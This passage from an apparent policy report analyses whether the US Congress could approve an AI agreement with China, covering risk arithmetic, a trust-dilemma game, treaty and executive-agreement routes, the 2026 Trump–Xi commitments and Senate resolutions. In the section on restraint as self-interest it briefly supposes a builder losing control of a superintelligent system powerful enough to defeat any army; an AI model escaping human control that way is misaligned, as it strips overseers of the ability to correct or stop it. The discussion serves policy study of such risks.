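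Congress would be very unlikely to accept poverty as a reason for leniency. In 2023, the year after the Senate voted on China's status under the Montreal Protocol, the House unanimously passed the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act, as Perlo notes. China has also changed its position slightly. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization negotiations, though it still calls itself one.

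### What an agreement without China would achieve

A climate treaty can do some good without covering every country. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so if American factories cut 100 tons and leakage adds 20 tons in China, the benefit is still a net cut of 80 tons.

The danger from AI may not add up the way emissions do. Suppose one American and one Chinese developer each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The world avoids catastrophe only if neither causes one, so the joint risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 10 percent, the joint risk is 19 percent, and stopping the American developer lowers it to 10 percent. If *p* is 90 percent, the joint risk is 99 percent, and stopping the American developer lowers it only to 90 percent.

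Stopping only the American developer lowers the risk by nine percentage points in both cases, but the risk that remains is very different. If each developer poses a 10 percent risk, stopping the Chinese one as well removes the other ten points, so a treaty that binds only the American developer removes about half the total risk. If each poses a 90 percent risk, stopping the second developer removes 90 points, ten times as much as stopping the first. The people most frightened of AI therefore have the strongest reason to insist on including China, while those who think the danger is moderate have a better case for the United States acting alone.

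The model is very crude. If both developers use the same flawed methods, the risks are not independent. In the extreme case, where either both would cause a catastrophe or neither would, stopping only one of them does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

If the American developer stopped, the Chinese developer might slow down and take more care without a rival to race, or it might hire the engineers the American company no longer needed. When each developer poses a 10 percent risk, stopping the American one would increase the total risk if it pushed the Chinese developer's risk above 19 percent.

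The model also leaves out time, although six months could be valuable if researchers used them well. It leaves out other countries as well. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without making anyone else stop, the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The only catastrophe in the model is one that harms everybody, but many American opponents of an agreement are more afraid that China will win.

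### Whether China wants an agreement or an advantage

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, argued in July 2026 that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. They think China intends to cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They also think China is behind, so it gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny China chips, software and cloud computing.

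Their evidence that China intends to cheat comes from its record on trade agreements and from the conduct of other governments. This is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence of China's plans for AI. Their second reason could even support the opposite conclusion, because a country that is behind and fears falling further behind has an interest in a freeze that both sides respect.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody could verify a treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. (According to a footnote, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) This argument is in tension with their own policy of keeping chips out of China. If the United States could track chips well enough to do that, it would already have part of what verification needs, though inspectors would still have to find out what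 the chips inside China were doing.

MIRI is more hopeful. Its April 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 about reckless competition between countries. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, has called for attention to "existential risks".

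These statements show that senior people in China take the danger seriously, or at least want to appear to. But MIRI chose them to support its case for a treaty, and none of them commits China to a limit on training AI. Kyoto is a reason not to read too much into them, because it suggests that a government can sincerely support an international regime without wanting to be bound by it. Zhang describes China as devoted to the protocol and willing to give way on many details to keep it alive, while consistently refusing a cap of its own.

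### Restraint as self-interest

Another argument for an agreement holds even if neither country is generous or particularly honest. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the countries in it. A rival with nuclear weapons might attack before the project was finished. The builder could lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. If the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

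From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Their table makes sense only if the payoffs are read this way. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing, so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9. With these payoffs, even verification that is far from perfect could give each country enough confidence to hold back.

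The one-in-nine figure depends entirely on the payoffs they chose. They agree with Dodge and Hochberg that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses look so similar. But they expect superintelligence to be easier to control, because building it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Such projects may become harder to spot. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 27,000 chips now would need 1,000 in three years, which is why their draft restricts research as well as training.

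The argument from self-interest gives little support to an agreement that exempts China. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction, so it decides to build. A treaty could change that decision without ruling out a Chinese project, but it would have to bring the chance of one below 10 percent, and a treaty that exempted China would do nothing to lower it.

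By the same reasoning, the United States would be right to build even with a 90 percent chance of losing control if it were certain that China would go ahead. That conclusion depends on treating Chinese dominance and human extinction as equally bad, and anyone who thinks extinction is much worse has a reason to stop at a much lower risk.

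## How Washington could block or bypass an unequal AI agreement

A president who wanted an AI agreement with China but could not find 67 senators to support it would have other options. Presidents make most US international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds Senate vote. Both houses of Congress approve some of these, and the president makes others alone. A president can also make a promise that has no legal force. Easier routes can usually require less of AI companies, and no route fully protects an agreement from the next president.

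### A treaty

An AI treaty might never reach a Senate vote. The president might not submit it, as happened with Kyoto, or the Foreign Relations Committee might hold it for years. If it did reach a vote, 34 senators could block it. Senators can also attach conditions to their consent. They might, for example, require American limits to lapse if Chinese companies exceed theirs, and the president would then have to get China to agree or drop the treaty.

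Ratification would not by itself stop an American company from training a model larger than the treaty allowed. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without becoming law that American courts will enforce. A treaty that obliged governments to prevent large training runs would almost certainly need legislation to set up inspections and penalties, which would give the House a say.

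The Senate has accepted this kind of intrusion before. On 24 April 1997, three months before it passed Byrd–Hagel, it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. The convention opens private chemical plants to international inspectors and binds both China and the United States. Congress passed the enabling legislation the following year. The comparison slightly overstates an AI treaty's chances, though. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and the American chemical industry supported the convention, whereas a limit on training would stop AI companies from building the product they most want to sell.

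A later president could probably leave an AI treaty without asking the Senate. In 2002, George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without settling who has the power to withdraw. A law passed to carry out an AI treaty would be harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal it. American companies might therefore still face limits after the country had left the treaty, unless Congress had written the law to expire with it.

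### An agreement that both houses approve

Congress can also approve an executive agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The Senate passed the NAFTA bill by 61 votes to 38 in November 1993, when a treaty would have needed 66 votes.

Congress could approve an AI agreement by passing an ordinary law. The bill would need a majority of the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, seven fewer than a treaty needs. Trade bills often need only a simple majority because they move under special rules that limit debate, but an AI bill would have to be given similar rules. A single law could approve the agreement, authorise inspections and set penalties, which makes legislation the most direct way to bind private developers.

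President Nixon took this route in 1972 with an openly unequal interim agreement on strategic arms. It froze missile launchers for five years at roughly their existing levels, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The administration argued that American bombers and multiple-warhead missiles, which the agreement did not limit, made up the difference. Congress approved the agreement but added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

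Jackson's demand was much like Byrd's first condition, but in 1972 Congress accepted unequal numbers and asked for equality in a later treaty, which Byrd refused to do in 1997. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI agreement whose terms look unequal, at least if the United States has an obvious advantage in another area.

Lawyers disagree about whether a president may withdraw from such an agreement without Congress, but its implementing legislation would stay in force until Congress repealed it. Congress could also try to forbid unilateral withdrawal, as it did for NATO in December 2023, though it is uncertain whether courts would uphold such a ban.

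### An agreement on the president's authority alone

If the president acts alone, Congress does not have to approve the agreement. Opponents would have to pass a law against it (probably over a veto), refuse to fund it, or persuade a court that the president had exceeded the office's powers. The president has less freedom to act alone on military AI, because a 1961 law bars committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments except by treaty or with legislation.

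A president's signature also cannot create new duties for private companies. The president needs powers that Congress has already granted, and for AI those powers are patchy. Export controls can keep chips out of China, but they are poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in the United States. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The order required only information, and its threshold was a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

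This route therefore suits agreements that require little more from American companies than reports and test results. Such agreements are also the least likely to provoke another Byrd–Hagel resolution, because American companies would lose little of their lead even if China reported less than it should.

### The promises of 2026

The last option is a political commitment, a promise that is not legally binding. Nobody in Congress can veto it, it places no duties on private developers, and a later president can stop keeping it. In March 2015, during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement that Congress had not approved. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018.

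The 2026 agreement on AI between the United States and China appears to be of this kind. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House and China's State Council issued nearly identical statements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. (The White House version calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.) They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

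In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

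American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade talks shortly before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The next round was due in November but had not taken place by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether officials met later that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their conversation was not the regular dialogue they had announced.

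The main result on AI from Shenzhen was an understanding about military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Bessent described it in a television interview the next day. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI system that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first promise, but it might satisfy the second as long as a person had ordered the operation.

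*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that this is the American account and that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump also said he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was.

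Neither the September nor the November step limits how capable an AI system may be or how much computing power a developer may use. Each applies equally to both countries, so a senator with Byrd's concerns would have little to object to. But the steps could easily lapse. American and Chinese officials held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

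### From equal terms to American dominance

On 6 November 2025, Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Cotton, the Republican who had written to Iran's leaders, introduced a resolution affirming that American dominance in AI is vital. It also applauds efforts to deny China advanced chips and emphasises that American companies must build the next generation of AI models in the United States. Byrd–Hagel set conditions for an international agreement, but none of the seven provisions listed in *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) concerns the terms of an agreement with China.

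Dominance is a harder standard to meet than Byrd's. A treaty that held both countries to the same limit would meet Byrd's first condition, but a senator who took the Coons–Cotton resolution literally could vote against it because China might eventually catch up. Such a senator might still accept a freeze that preserved the American lead. Coons's office put the American advantage in computing power at 43 to 120 times China's total. An agreement could leave much of that advantage unrestricted, as Nixon's did with American bombers, but China would then have less reason to sign.

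The Coons–Cotton resolution also had far fewer sponsors than Byrd–Hagel, with six (three from each party) compared with 65. On 1 May 2026 Coons and Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a broader resolution on the threat from China, with seven Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. One of its eight aims is to keep the American lead in AI and other technologies. Coons warned that the United States must not "give away the store" in negotiations (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Ricketts, 14 colleagues introduce bipartisan resolution highlighting Chinese threat*, 2026).

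The two resolutions had 18 sponsors in total, including four senators who sponsored both. Coons's office announced their introduction but did not say that the Senate had adopted either one. They are good evidence that senators in both parties want to stay ahead of China, but not of how the full Senate would vote on a particular agreement.

Other senators want to negotiate limits. On 23 September 2026, as Xi's visit began, 17 Democrats led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. They wanted "technological verification" of any agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).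 The senators noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on verifiable limits to nuclear weapons.

A mutual pause would also meet Byrd's first condition. But 17 senators are 50 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty, and asking a president to consider a pause is easier than voting for one.

Some senators want both an agreement with China and a technological advantage over it. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois signed the September letter after sponsoring the Coons–Ricketts resolution. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts also signed the letter. She appeared at a news conference about the summit with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A country can consistently negotiate with a rival while denying it technology, but China may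 find it harder to trust a limit proposed by a country that is trying to hold it back.

At least one House Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, has openly supported cooperation with China on AI. He co-chairs the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus with Democrat Tom Suozzi. On 24 September, the two co-chairs and the caucus's AI working group urged Trump to seek stronger coordination with China on testing and incident reporting (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). A week earlier, 26 House Democrats had called for AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). These members' views would matter if an agreement needed legislation.

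### Rules for American developers alone

Opponents can also object that a purely domestic law would leave Chinese companies unrestricted. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports. Two months later in Shenzhen he favoured minimum guardrails shared with China, but on the same day he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent argued that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to stay ahead.

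The objection that China is exempt is much stronger against a research pause than against a testing requirement. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If a law makes the American companies test each finished model for a month before release, their public products will be only five months ahead. But they can keep doing research during the tests, so the gap need not shrink further with each new model. If a law instead halts all their research for a month, they lose a month of progress each time, and six halts would use up the whole lead.

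The 17 senators argued that talks with Beijing should not delay stronger American safeguards, according to IANS. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1, in July 2025, to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have restricted state regulation of AI for years. The provision's supporters, including Ted Cruz of Texas, had argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold the United States back against China. Many senators were thinking about child safety, artists' rights or the powers of the states, so the vote is not a clean test of how much they cared about competition with China. Still, almost none of them thought that competition was a good enough reason to keep the provision.

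A federal law would be harder to pass than the 99–1 vote might suggest. Even if it survived a filibuster and passed the House, Trump could veto it. Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both houses, a higher bar than for a treaty.

### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and take over in January 2027. They will then chair the Foreign Relations Committee and largely decide which agreements and bills come to a vote. They could also hold hearings on what the administration has promised China, or bring up a resolution with their own terms for an AI agreement. But they cannot negotiate with China or make Trump submit a treaty.

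Democrats will also still need Republican votes to approve a treaty. Before the elections they held 47 seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, so they would have had to gain 20 to reach 67 on their own. Even then they might not have voted together, since several Democrats sponsored resolutions calling for American leadership or dominance in AI.

The Senate has approved treaties with rivals with votes from both parties. In December 2010 it voted 71 to 26 for New START, which set the same limit on deployed nuclear warheads for the United States and Russia. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, after President Obama had promised to spend heavily on modernising American nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might need a similar bargain, perhaps tighter controls on chips or more money for military AI, but either would make the treaty harder for Beijing to accept. A Republican president could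 probably win over more Republican senators than Obama did, but nothing Trump agreed with Xi in 2026 requires their votes.
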